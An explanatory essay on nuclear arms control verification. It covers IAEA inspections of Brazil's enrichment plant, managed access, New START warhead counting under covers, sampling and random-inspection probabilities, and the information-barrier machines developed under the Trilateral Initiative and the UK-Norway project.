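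Brazil argued on commercial grounds, saying that its centrifuge had two magnetic bearings where others had one and that this gave it a significant advantage over competitors. Two hours would reportedly not be long enough to shield the machines from foreign inspectors. Brazil also considered bargaining over the terms normal. Its ambassador for disarmament, Sérgio de Queiroz Duarte, said that any country with a new facility has to discuss with the IAEA how inspections will work.

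The agency argued that it needed to see more of the centrifuges to be sure nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme. Brazil's history added to the concern, because it had run a covert weapons programme from 1975 to the late 1980s. Rumours also persisted that the covers would hide a design Brazil had obtained secretly, perhaps from Germany or Pakistan, although its science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. The timing was bad for Brazil too, because A. Q. Khan had just admitted supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

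Brazil barred inspectors from viewing much of the plant when they visited in April 2004. When they returned on 19 October, they could see pipes and valves but not other parts of the centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*. They visited again in November, and on the 25th the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He was confident that it would allow credible inspections and still protect Brazil's commercial secrets.

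The terms were confidential, but Squassoni and Fite describe the apparent compromise. Brazil could shroud the bearings in the first module, a group of four cascades. For later modules it would have to redesign the centrifuge casings, presumably so that they would hide the bearings without a separate cover. The IAEA would add surveillance and other controls at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

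For tracking uranium, this looks like a reasonable compromise. The bearings don't affect where the gas goes next, so an inspector loses little if the cover is small and the pipes stay visible. Uranium has to enter and leave the machines whatever happens inside them, and the IAEA gained closer monitoring of both steps. Its officials were reportedly confident in the approach.

The compromise could not settle the rumours about where the design came from, because the cover that inspectors had to accept to protect a legitimate invention would also have hidden a stolen one. Governments worried about Khan's customers had reason to want an answer, but the inspectors' job under the safeguards agreement was to account for Brazil's uranium.

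### Article 7 and the American exclusion

Resende was a declared plant, and everyone knew what inspectors had come to check. Under an additional protocol, inspectors can also ask to visit places with no declared nuclear material, where the host may have secrets unrelated to uranium. They normally have to give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site.

Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol gives a state the right to managed access, which it can request to stop the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The state can tell the IAEA in advance which places at a site might need managed access. The state and the IAEA then have to agree on arrangements, such as choosing a different route for inspectors or covering a piece of equipment.

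The article also limits what the state can hide. The arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or to resolve a question about the state's declarations. A host can't use managed access to close off the only relevant room and then claim the inspection was complete. The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to balance secrecy and verification in a similar way for inspections of suspect sites.

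The inspectors and the host may disagree about how much access is necessary, and no third party is on site to decide. The inspectors can propose another way to answer the question. If the host still refuses, they can report that they could not answer it, and the Board of Governors can take up the matter.

The inspection of Parchin, an Iranian military site, was an extreme case of such an arrangement. The IAEA suspected that Iran had carried out explosives experiments there relevant to nuclear weapons. In September 2015, under a separate agreement with the agency, Iranian staff took the environmental samples under IAEA monitoring but without inspectors beside them. The agency said its procedures ensured that the samples were authentic. Critics thought inspectors should have taken them, for much the same reason that Gordon and colleagues had distrusted a camera operated by a plant employee.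 Laboratories found two uranium particles that appeared to be man-made, which the agency considered too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there.

The United States negotiated much stronger protection. Its additional protocol, which it signed in 1998 and brought into force in 2009, follows the model text but adds a national security exclusion. The government can refuse to apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to places and information associated with them. It can also offer managed access to such places.

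Unlike Article 7, the exclusion lets the American government block an inspection altogether. The government decides for itself whether national security is at stake, and the inspectors cannot insist on any minimum level of access.

Excluding weapons sites from inspection is easier to defend for a country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. Inspectors in the United States are not trying to establish that it has no weapons programme, so they can leave those sites alone. In a country that has promised not to make nuclear weapons, a military site might be the best place to look for a secret programme. Brazilian officials nevertheless suggested that any additional protocol they accepted would have an exclusion like the American one. Squassoni and Fite thought such comments might further reduce confidence in Brazil.

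### Counting warheads under covers

The United States and Russia excluded the IAEA from their weapons sites, but for many years they admitted each other's inspectors. Both countries already knew how to build nuclear weapons, but each still wanted to conceal its own designs. The inspectors were there only to count the warheads on a missile.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, which were less sensitive, before they accepted inspections of long-range ones (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, extended inspection to the long-range missiles. It was in force from 1994 to 2009, and New START replaced it in 2011.

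START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and check that it carried no more than that number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. When inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base, the host told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads themselves.

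The missile's crew first opened or removed its nose, which they could do out of the inspectors' sight, and placed covers over the warheads. The covers hid the exact shape of the reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. Inspectors then looked at the front of the missile and counted the covered objects, without touching the warheads or taking them apart.

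The covers had to leave the number of warheads visible, and the two sides sometimes disagreed about whether they did. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia's covers, and the way its crews fitted them, had in some cases hampered American inspectors, who could not establish that the missile carried no more warheads than START assigned to it. A cover that hides a warhead's shape well may be large enough to hide the gap between two warheads, or a second warhead.

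Some of the objects on a missile might not be warheads. If the host declared an object non-nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector under New START. They did not have to prove that the other objects were real warheads, because the treaty limited the number each side could deploy, and a host gained nothing by declaring too many. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would reverse the incentive. A host could hand over fakes and keep the real warheads, and counting covered objects would not expose the fakes.

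Baker found no known major failures in the verification systems for START and New START. That is a good record, though it would not include undiscovered violations. Each country also watched the other's missiles by satellite and tracked test flights by radar, so inspectors' visits to individual missiles were not the only way to detect a false declaration.

The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before pausing them in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. The inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. The United States denied this and in January 2023 declared Russia in breach of the treaty.

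On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases and said it was absurd to expect Russia to open such places to American inspectors. He did not give the risk of revealing warhead designs as a reason. The United States rejected the suspension as legally invalid, and in June it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

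## Drawing conclusions from few and partial visits

American and Russian inspectors could pick any missile at a base, so a host that overloaded some of its missiles risked exposure on every visit. Inspectors at enrichment plants also choose at random which cylinders to measure and which days to visit, so the operator can't limit its cheating to those that will go unchecked. How much the inspectors can conclude about the cylinders and days they skip depends on how much uranium a cheat would need to take and how long the evidence would last.

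### How much uranium, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms in low enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in processing.

The agency also set goals for how quickly it should detect the loss of such an amount. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2006 that inspectors should have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kilograms in low enriched uranium within a year, and should detect the secret production of 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium within a month with "high confidence". An advisory group of safeguards experts proposed numerical goals of this kind in 1977, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

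Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) that the IAEA's detection goals were too lax. He thought the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, and he objected to the one-month detection goal. The IAEA itself estimates that a well-prepared state could turn a pure compound of highly enriched uranium into weapon components in one to three weeks, and metal even faster. Cochran found the estimate for metal realistic, because by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

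His point about time is hard to answer, because an inspection could meet the goal and still come too late to stop a bomb. The goals make more sense as a deterrent, since a government that expects exposure within weeks has to be ready for the consequences. The agency now sets targets state by state and commonly chooses samples that have a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of including a falsified item. It can relax its checks where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work anywhere in the country.

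### Balancing the books

Inspectors begin with material accountancy, which works much like stocktaking in a shop. Over a period, usually a year, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

At a plant that handles gas, the amount of uranium unaccounted for is rarely zero, even if everyone is honest, because scales and samples are imprecise and some uranium sticks to the insides of pipes. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant, so the error in kilograms grows with the plant. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) puts the typical error at 13 kilograms of uranium-235 a year for a plant with a capacity of 500 tonnes of separative work, and at 236 kilograms, about three times the significant quantity, for a plant of 9,000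 tonnes. An operator of the larger plant could remove enough for a bomb, report the shortfall accurately, and blame measurement error.

An operator could also take uranium from a cylinder and leave the books unchanged. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring the cylinder, but they don't have to measure them all. The IAEA calculates the number it needs as:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of cylinders, β is the chance inspectors will accept of missing a theft, and D is the fewest cylinders a thief could empty to get a significant quantity. In the 2010 paper, a 3,000-tonne plant fills 318 product cylinders a year, each holding about 69 kilograms of uranium-235. A thief would have to empty two, so D is 2. For a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one of the emptied cylinders, inspectors need to measure 94. For a 90 per cent chance, they need to measure 218.

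A careful thief would take a little material from many cylinders. Inspectors would then be more likely to pick an affected cylinder but less likely to notice anything wrong with it. So they check most of the cylinders in their sample with quick radiation readings and send material from a smaller number to a laboratory for precise analysis.

Accountancy reveals how much uranium the plant handles and how enriched it is, which may interest a competitor, but it doesn't require anyone to look at a centrifuge. A state can ask the IAEA to draw a separate accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure only what enters and leaves it. The agency's 2019 guidance on enrichment plants sets the goal of having all arrivals and departures of material available for checking and verifying at least 20 per cent of the flow, chosen at random. Inspectors often use the operator's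 own scales, which are the most accurate available, and test them with weights that they keep at the plant under seal.

### Seals, cameras and swipes

A measurement stays useful after inspectors leave only if the inspectors can tell whether anyone has disturbed what they measured. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge and gets much of it from seals and cameras.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a cylinder, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. The simplest seal is a numbered, uniquely marked tag on a loop of wire. Electronic seals monitor a loop, often of fibre-optic cable, and log every opening. If the seal is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again, and the host doesn't need to show them. If it is broken, the agency remeasures the material before drawing any conclusion about theft, because the seal may have broken by accident.

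Cameras can show whether someone moved a cylinder or attached one at an unexpected time. They also reveal more than seals do, and the host has to agree to where they point. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) suggested aiming cameras at the pipes and using software to report changes without releasing the pictures. That would keep the layout secret, but inspectors would have to trust the software.

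Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths called swipes, and the laboratory can analyse the particles on them one at a time, even particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Averaging over the whole cloth instead could hide a few highly enriched particles among many ordinary ones. To avoid bringing in particles from another site, inspectors work in pairs and can swipe their own hands and clothing before they enter. The results show what enrichment levels the plant has handled but reveal very little about how its centrifuges work.

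Marvin Miller, a proliferation specialist whom Cochran quotes, judged that swipes had dramatically improved confidence that the IAEA could detect secret production of highly enriched uranium. Swipes are much less useful for detecting extra uranium secretly made at the plant's normal enrichment, because its particles look like those from declared production.

### Declarations the operator can't take back

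If inspectors come once a month on a known date, an operator can tidy up its records and cylinders before they arrive. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York proposed a way round this in 1984 for the planned American plant at Portsmouth. The mailbox scheme, as inspectors call it, works in three steps:

1. The operator enters details of its cylinders every day in a tamper-resistant computer, the "mailbox", and cannot later change them.
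2. It keeps each cylinder at the plant for an agreed time before using it or shipping it.
3. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates, open the mailbox and check the entries against the cylinders.

The operator has to make its entries before it knows which day the inspectors will check, so any false entry risks detection. The holding period keeps the evidence available for them to examine. The inspectors get weights, enrichments and cylinder numbers, and don't need a live view of the plant.

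Holding cylinders costs the operator money, and frequent visits cost the agency money. Boyer and colleagues calculated in 2006 that a 1,000-tonne plant would have to hold cylinders for 32 days with 6 random visits a year, but for only 14 days with 14 visits. They thought 10 to 14 visits would suit both sides.

They also extended the mailbox to undeclared feed, which is uranium supplied to a plant in secret. This uranium is never recorded, so the books still balance. The 1983 approach had no measure to detect it, even though, by the paper's count, inspectors were visiting enrichment plants up to 17 to 21 times a year.

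Under the Brookhaven proposal, the operator would also log each cylinder when connecting it to the cascades or disconnecting it. An inspector who found a connected cylinder that wasn't in the log would have caught a violation in progress. Cameras at the connection points could start recording when the inspectors announced themselves, in case staff tried to remove a cylinder before the inspectors reached it.

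### The odds of arriving at the right time

How many random visits would that take? In the Brookhaven example of undeclared production, the plant needs 19 days to make a significant quantity of low enriched uranium. The operator avoids the 14 days when it knows that inspectors will be there for the annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days. The chance of detection is:

PD = 1 − (1 − T/T0)^r

T is the number of days on which an inspector could find the evidence, T0 is the number of days on which the cheating could take place, and r is the number of random visits. A single visit has a 19 in 351 chance of falling on a day when the evidence could be found, so it misses about 94.6 per cent of the time. The chance that 13 visits all miss is 0.946 to the power of 13, or about 48.5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have a 51.5 per cent chance of catching the operator with 13 visits, and slightly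 less than a 50 per cent chance with 12.

That is a modest chance for one attempt, but an operator that did this every year for three years would have about an 89 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

A faster violation is harder to detect. If the operator used twice as much capacity and finished in 10 days, the chance of detection would fall to 31 per cent. If the violation and all evidence of it lasted one day, the same 13 visits would have only a 3.6 per cent chance of detecting it, and the agency would need 243 visits a year to get back to 50 per cent. Some violations, such as copying a computer file, can take much less than a day.

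The IAEA bases this kind of calculation on how long evidence stays detectable, which can be much longer than the violation itself. If one day's cheating left particles on a wall for 100 days, the chance that at least one of 13 visits fell within that time would be about 99 per cent. Random visits therefore work well against violations that take weeks or leave lasting traces, but poorly against brief ones that leave little evidence.

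The formula is optimistic in assuming that an inspector who arrives on the right day always recognises the evidence, that the operator can't delay entry long enough to remove it, and that nobody has told the operator the date in advance. Thirteen clean visits also don't prove that an operator is honest, since one who was cheating would get the same result nearly half the time.

The agency combines visits with the accounts, swipe samples and other information about the country to reach a judgement, which it publishes without a percentage. For 2024, for example, it concluded that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

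### Monitoring between visits

By 2010 the IAEA had introduced a model approach for enrichment plants that included random inspections and the mailbox, which let it look for undeclared feed. But Boyer and colleagues concluded that year that unannounced visits could catch production of highly enriched uranium only if a plant needed about 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity, which was likely only in small plants.

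Goldston and colleagues analysed a faster case. A 500-tonne plant with a month's output of low enriched uranium in stock could rearrange its pipes and then make 1.7 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium in three days. If inspectors could detect this only by arriving during those three days, 13 random visits would give them about an 11 per cent chance of doing so. The real chance would be higher because rearranging the pipes would take extra time and leave traces, but inspectors might not find those traces until after the uranium had gone.

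Instruments that stay in the plant can close much of this gap. An online enrichment monitor sits on a main pipe that carries gas to or from a group of cascades. A detector measures gamma rays from uranium-235 to determine how much of that isotope is in the gas. Sensors measure the gas's pressure and temperature, which the instrument uses to calculate the total amount of uranium. The enrichment is the ratio of uranium-235 to total uranium. A reading far above the declared level would give inspectors reason to enter the cascade hall at once.

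The monitor would not catch undeclared feed that the plant enriched to its normal level. To catch that, inspectors also need to know how much gas is flowing, which they usually learn from the operator's own scales under the cylinders. Goldston and colleagues wanted the agency to have flow meters under its own seal. They also pointed out that an operator could defeat the system by saying it had shut part of the plant for maintenance. Their suggested remedies included seals that report remotely when someone opens a critical pipe connection, and sensors for the hydrogen fluoride that forms when uranium hexafluoride escapes into damp air.

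To protect the operator's data, Goldston and colleagues suggested that two bits from each instrument every six hours might be enough, one to show whether it was working and one to show whether a person should come and look. The 2010 paper considered a similar system using coloured status lights, but noted that inspectors in Vienna would not have the data to confirm that the instruments had made their measurements. They would still have to visit to check for tampering.

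They would also have to respond quickly to breakdowns. According to the 2010 paper, a week without data at a 9,000-tonne plant would leave more than 16 significant quantities of low enriched product unmeasured.

The IAEA uses both old and new methods. Its 2019 guidance describes a yearly stocktaking and surprise access to the cascade halls, along with interim inspections (usually monthly), random unannounced visits, or both. Seals, cameras and swipe samples support all of these, and some plants use mailbox declarations. The use of permanent monitors varies more from plant to plant. The British plant at Capenhurst had removed an older enrichment monitor by 2019 and was waiting for a replacement, while Georges Besse II supplies readings from its scales.

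The IAEA installed one of the newer enrichment monitors at Natanz in Iran in January 2016, under the 2015 nuclear deal. In June 2022 Iran had the monitor removed, along with 27 of the agency's cameras at various sites. Inspectors could still measure the uranium that Iran showed them, but they no longer had a continuous record of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and reinstalling the cameras later could not show how many it had made in the meantime.

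## Measuring a secret object behind an information barrier

Inspectors can weigh and sample a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride and send the results to Vienna. A warhead's plutonium core, called a pit, is much harder to check. A detector good enough to show that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium can also reveal the plutonium's mass and exact composition.

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to let inspectors check such objects without learning these details. The two countries had more plutonium than their shrinking arsenals needed, and they wanted to show the world that the surplus would not go back into weapons. Voluntary offer agreements could not show this, because a state can take back what it offers. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the Initiative, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the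 United States was free to withdraw the two tonnes of plutonium and ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium it placed under IAEA safeguards in 1993. The Initiative aimed to make such submissions permanent.

### Choosing what to verify

*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo published by the London research group VERTIC, describes several levels of verification that the negotiators considered. States could have converted their plutonium into an unclassified form before inspection, but that would have been slow and expensive. At the other extreme, inspectors could have followed warheads from the moment crews took them off their missiles, or confirmed that each object was a component of a particular warhead, but the negotiators thought either approach would put too many secrets at risk. They decided to accept plutonium in its classified form and check only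 that it was suitable for weapons, not that it came from a warhead.

A state could therefore submit spare plutonium that had never been in a weapon, keep all its warheads, and pass the inspection without cheating. That was acceptable for a scheme meant to lock up surplus material, because plutonium under permanent inspection can't go into new weapons wherever it came from. The same inspection would not be enough for a treaty that required countries to destroy warheads.

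The negotiators also needed to decide how many containers to check. Their working assumption was that losing about 1 per cent of the stock could signal a strategic change. This threshold is far looser than the IAEA's usual one, a single bomb's worth of material, but one more bomb makes little difference to a country that has thousands. It also keeps the number of measurements manageable. If a store held 10,000 containers and 100 were false, inspectors using the IAEA's sampling formula would need to measure 228 for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one false one.

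The negotiators first looked for a detector that would pick up nothing classified, so that inspectors could use it without restriction. They found none, and showing inspectors the raw data would also have raised a problem under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They turned instead to an information barrier, equipment and procedures that process secret measurements and release only an agreed answer. Some barriers compare an object with a template, a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. The Initiative chose to test for attributes, agreed properties that the object must have.

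### Inside the AVNG

The Initiative's design is known as the AVNG. It tests a sealed container for three attributes:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

The ratio separates weapons plutonium from most of the plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel. Plutonium-240 builds up as fuel stays in a reactor, and weapon designers want little of it because it gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. The negotiators left the mass threshold open so that each site could have its own. The Russian laboratory that later built an AVNG used a threshold of two kilograms.

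A germanium detector measures the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container. Each isotope of plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the relative strengths of these gamma rays give the proportions of the isotopes. A neutron counter helps find the plutonium's mass. When a plutonium-240 nucleus splits on its own, it releases several neutrons almost at once, so the rate at which neutrons arrive in groups indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. Suppose the neutron measurement gives 231 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma-ray measurement gives a plutonium-240 share of 6.6 per cent. The total mass of plutonium is then 231 grams divided by 0.066, or 3.5 kilograms.

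A measurement goes as follows:

1. Staff put the sealed container inside the neutron counter and close the door.
2. Both detectors collect data, preferably at the same time, so that the machine holds classified readings for as short a time as possible.
3. Computers calculate the ratio and the mass, and a separate unit compares them with the thresholds.
4. A one-way data line carries the yes or no answers out to a panel of green and red lights.

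*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how the specification keeps everything else inside the barrier. Classified data exist only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The computers have no hard drives and run their programs from read-only chips. Shielding blocks electromagnetic signals in both directions. Operators control the machine with a few simple switches.

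A separate device, the security watchdog, monitors for intrusion. If someone opens a door during a secret measurement, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data. The power stays off until someone takes the machine out of its secure mode and a set time passes.

Three green lights give the inspector much less information than an ordinary IAEA measurement. With a two-kilogram threshold, for example, a host could remove more than a kilogram from a 3.5-kilogram object and still pass. A higher threshold would prevent this, but the inspector would also learn more about the object.

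### Certification and authentication

*Information barriers and authentication* (MacArthur and Wolford, 2001) sets two requirements for an information barrier. It must release no classified information, and the inspector must be convinced that the barrier's output accurately represents the object inside. The host's check that the equipment reveals no secrets is called certification, and the inspector's check that it works as claimed is called authentication.

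Certification has to cover unintended leaks. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007) recommends testing for radio and sound emissions, and for subtler clues such as the length of a measurement, since a shorter measurement may indicate a stronger source.

Each side wants to examine the machine privately and then keep the other away from it, but whichever side handles it last could alter it after the other has finished. *The Attribute Measurement Technique* (MacArthur, Langner and colleagues) raises this problem for any machine that one side builds and the other then checks. The host has the stronger claim to go last, because the machine will hold the host's secrets and sit on the host's site. After the first secret measurement, the inspector may be unable to take the machine away for examination, in case some trace of the data remains.

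The main danger for an inspector is a hidden switch that makes the machine work correctly during tests but give false answers in use. A host with such a switch could submit a fake, get three green lights and keep the real plutonium. Tolk warns that performance testing won't detect the switch. The information barrier also makes cheating easier, because it hides the readings that would expose the fake.

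The Initiative's working group considered two ways to supply the machines. If the IAEA built them, the states would review them first, which might take 18 months. Mayhew, in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that a state that rejected a machine might not explain why or return it. The states could instead build several copies, and the IAEA could take one away to examine and put the rest under seal. The group thought the second option more workable, but the Initiative ended before the parties decided.

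### Giving the inspector reasons to believe the lights

Choosing among identical machines at random makes it risky to tamper with any of them. Suppose a host builds ten and secretly alters one. The inspector picks one machine for use and five others to take apart. The altered machine has a 10 per cent chance of going into use and a 50 per cent chance of being taken apart. If the host alters two, the chance that one goes into use and the other is not taken apart falls slightly, to about 9 per cent, while the chance that the inspector takes at least one of them apart rises to 78 per cent.

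The host can check all ten machines before the inspector chooses. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Measurement Systems* sets out a five-step procedure in which certification covers whichever system the parties eventually use. But random selection works only if the inspector's laboratory can recognise an alteration, and the inspector must choose before any machine measures a secret object.

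The AVNG also has an open mode, in which inspectors can watch it measure an unclassified object and see the full data as well as the lights. In secure mode, the default, they see only the lights. A groove in the container marks its contents as unclassified, and the machine allows open mode only when its sensors detect the groove. A correct result in open mode gives inspectors some reason to trust the lights in secure mode, provided the machine measures the same way in both.

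To make sure of this, the builders used two computers. One controls the machine and receives the signals about the container and the mode. The other analyses the measurements and receives no such signals, because data can pass only from the measurement computer to the control computer. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that without this separation, results in open mode would not be reliable evidence about secure mode. The separation removes the easiest way to trigger a hidden switch. But the measurement computer must still receive data from the detectors, so a dishonest programmer might use an unusual pattern of radiation as the trigger.

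Open-mode tests need plutonium whose stated mass and composition the inspector can trust. The best test objects would come from the stock the inspector wants to verify, but the inspector can't confirm their contents without learning secrets. The parties must therefore use unclassified reference sources, which may be quite unlike the real objects. Langner and colleagues also suggested an electronic device that imitates a detector's signals, which would let inspectors test the rest of the machine without relying on material the host controls.

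Designing the machine together can also help, because the inspector learns how each part should work. MacArthur and colleagues propose that each side build its own copy from the agreed design, so that the inspector could examine one copy thoroughly and compare its results with those of the host's machine. They acknowledge that joint design doesn't solve the whole problem and becomes harder with more than two parties.

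American laboratories built two early prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that occurred in secure mode but not in open mode. Engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because the machines gave no diagnostic information in secure mode. Langner and colleagues suggested a display that would show error codes only to the host, with a one-way line to assure inspectors that the host wasn't tampering with the machine while reading them.

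That would help the host's engineers, but the inspector would still have to trust the host's account of what had gone wrong. The faults also weakened the case for open-mode tests, since an inspector who relies on them has to assume the machine works the same way in secure mode.

### Los Alamos, 2000

The second prototype was the centrepiece of the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, which American scientists held for a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in the summer of 2000. Technical experts from both countries' Trilateral Initiative teams took part, although the demonstration was not an Initiative event.

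This machine tested six attributes. Besides the three in the Initiative's design, it checked that the plutonium was not an oxide, that it had a roughly symmetrical shape, and that it dated from before 1997. These extra tests made it harder to pass off other plutonium as a pit. The mass threshold was only 500 grams. The United States had already declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits contain at least that much, so a green light would reveal nothing new about them.

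The Americans first measured two unclassified samples in open mode, an uneven stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode and measured a real nuclear weapon component. Afterwards the Russians chose the oxide for a second measurement, this time in secure mode, to see whether the lights showed the same results as before. The Americans also showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

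The demonstration showed that a nuclear-weapon state could trust a barrier enough to measure a real weapon component in front of foreign experts. The Americans also wanted to persuade the Russians that an inspector could fully authenticate the system. The Russian visitors could look at the equipment up close and question its designers, which is a much weaker check than taking it apart in their own laboratory.

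### Sarov, 2009

American and Russian laboratories continued working on the AVNG after the Initiative ended. The Russian weapons institute at Sarov built one under contract and demonstrated it to American observers over three days in June 2009.

The Americans stayed in a conference room outside the secure area. They followed the work by telephone each morning and watched a video of it in the afternoon, with Russian experts there to answer questions. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over something unpredictable, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording.

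Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the lights were correct in every test. A 3.5-kilogram plutonium source with an isotope ratio of 0.07 passed on all three attributes. A one-kilogram source with the same ratio was too light to pass the mass test, and another with a ratio of 0.25 was expected to fail on both ratio and mass. The operators also tried a dummy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. They simulated a classified object by filling in the groove on a container, then measured it again in secure mode.

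The operators then tried to disrupt the system by opening the door to the electronics room during secure mode, opening the neutron counter during a measurement, pressing the emergency stop and switching off the power. The system shut down as intended. When they replaced the calibration sources with an empty container, the calibration failed, as it should have.

The tests left out some hard cases. The published list of measurements does not include a fourth reference source, which held two kilograms of plutonium with a ratio of 0.10. Those values are right at both thresholds, where measurement error matters most. The "classified" object was a known reference source, so the demonstration did not test the machine on a warhead component.

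The reference sources came from Russia, but the Americans had some independent reason to trust them. Another Russian institute had measured the sources and sent the data to the United States, where specialists confirmed the analysis. That institute then sealed the containers, and the operators checked the seals during the demonstration. Thron and colleagues conclude that authentication generally can't give absolute confidence and has to combine many such measures. The demonstration made fraud harder, but the Americans did not examine the machine in person during the tests.

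### Britain and Norway try it together

In 2007 Britain and Norway began what they called the first joint research of this kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Norwegian reviewers had pointed out that a country left out of the design process might not trust the result even if the technology worked. But Britain could not share any information with Norway that would help someone design a weapon, so the project had to work without it.

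The two countries designed a simple barrier together, and each built a prototype from standard commercial parts. The host could replace individual modules on request so that the inspector could take the originals away to check. The first version detected cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for plutonium, and gave a single red or green result.

The two countries tested the barrier in June 2009 during a mock dismantlement in Norway. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed host and the British played the inspectors. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported that both prototypes worked. However, the host supplied the equipment, and the exercise did not include authenticating it. The teams showed that they could fit a barrier into a dismantlement procedure, but the inspectors were assuming that its readings were genuine.

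In a second exercise, at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010, the Norwegians were the inspectors. The host would not give them building plans or discuss how the warhead containers were made, so they could not judge whether the host could fool a radiation detector, and they did not develop a suitable inspection strategy. An inspector who can authenticate the measuring equipment may still need to know a good deal about the container and the room.

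The project later moved on to plutonium. In 2012 the team measured samples at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved the analysis and tested it on recognised plutonium standards in 2014. By 2015 the barrier could confirm, in a laboratory, that weapons-grade plutonium was present, but it did not measure the plutonium's mass.

The team also wrote two versions of the software to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One used a high-level language, which is easier to read, but the inspector also has to trust the compiler, the program that translates it into machine instructions. The other used assembly language, which is closer to machine instructions but harder to read. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments stress that the barrier is a "research tool" and that several factors would make it challenging to use in real inspections.

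### Why the Trilateral Initiative ended

By November 2001, according to Shea, Russia and the United States were close to settling on a model verification agreement. But both countries had new presidents. The Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that Non-Proliferation Treaty members had adopted in 2000, which included the Initiative, and Putin's government was less supportive than its predecessor. In September 2002 the parties declared the work a success and ended it, leaving each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre.

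The two countries had also disagreed about what to submit. Cliff and colleagues report that the United States wanted Russia to submit the same amount and form of plutonium as it did. The Americans planned to submit whole pits, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls. Russia's representative on the IAEA Board asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. A separate deal in 2000 on disposing of surplus plutonium drew attention away from the Initiative, and the parties never agreed on when plutonium would count as permanently unusable for weapons. Cost was probably a smaller obstacle, since one unofficial estimate was only $10 million a year.

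Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have solved the remaining problems, including authentication, if their governments had given them more time. The Initiative's working group went further, reporting that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. That seems too generous, because the inspectors still had no agreed way to authenticate the machine. At the 2014 seminar, Shea himself described authentication as unresolved. The work stopped in 2002 because of the political change, but that doesn't mean the system was ready.

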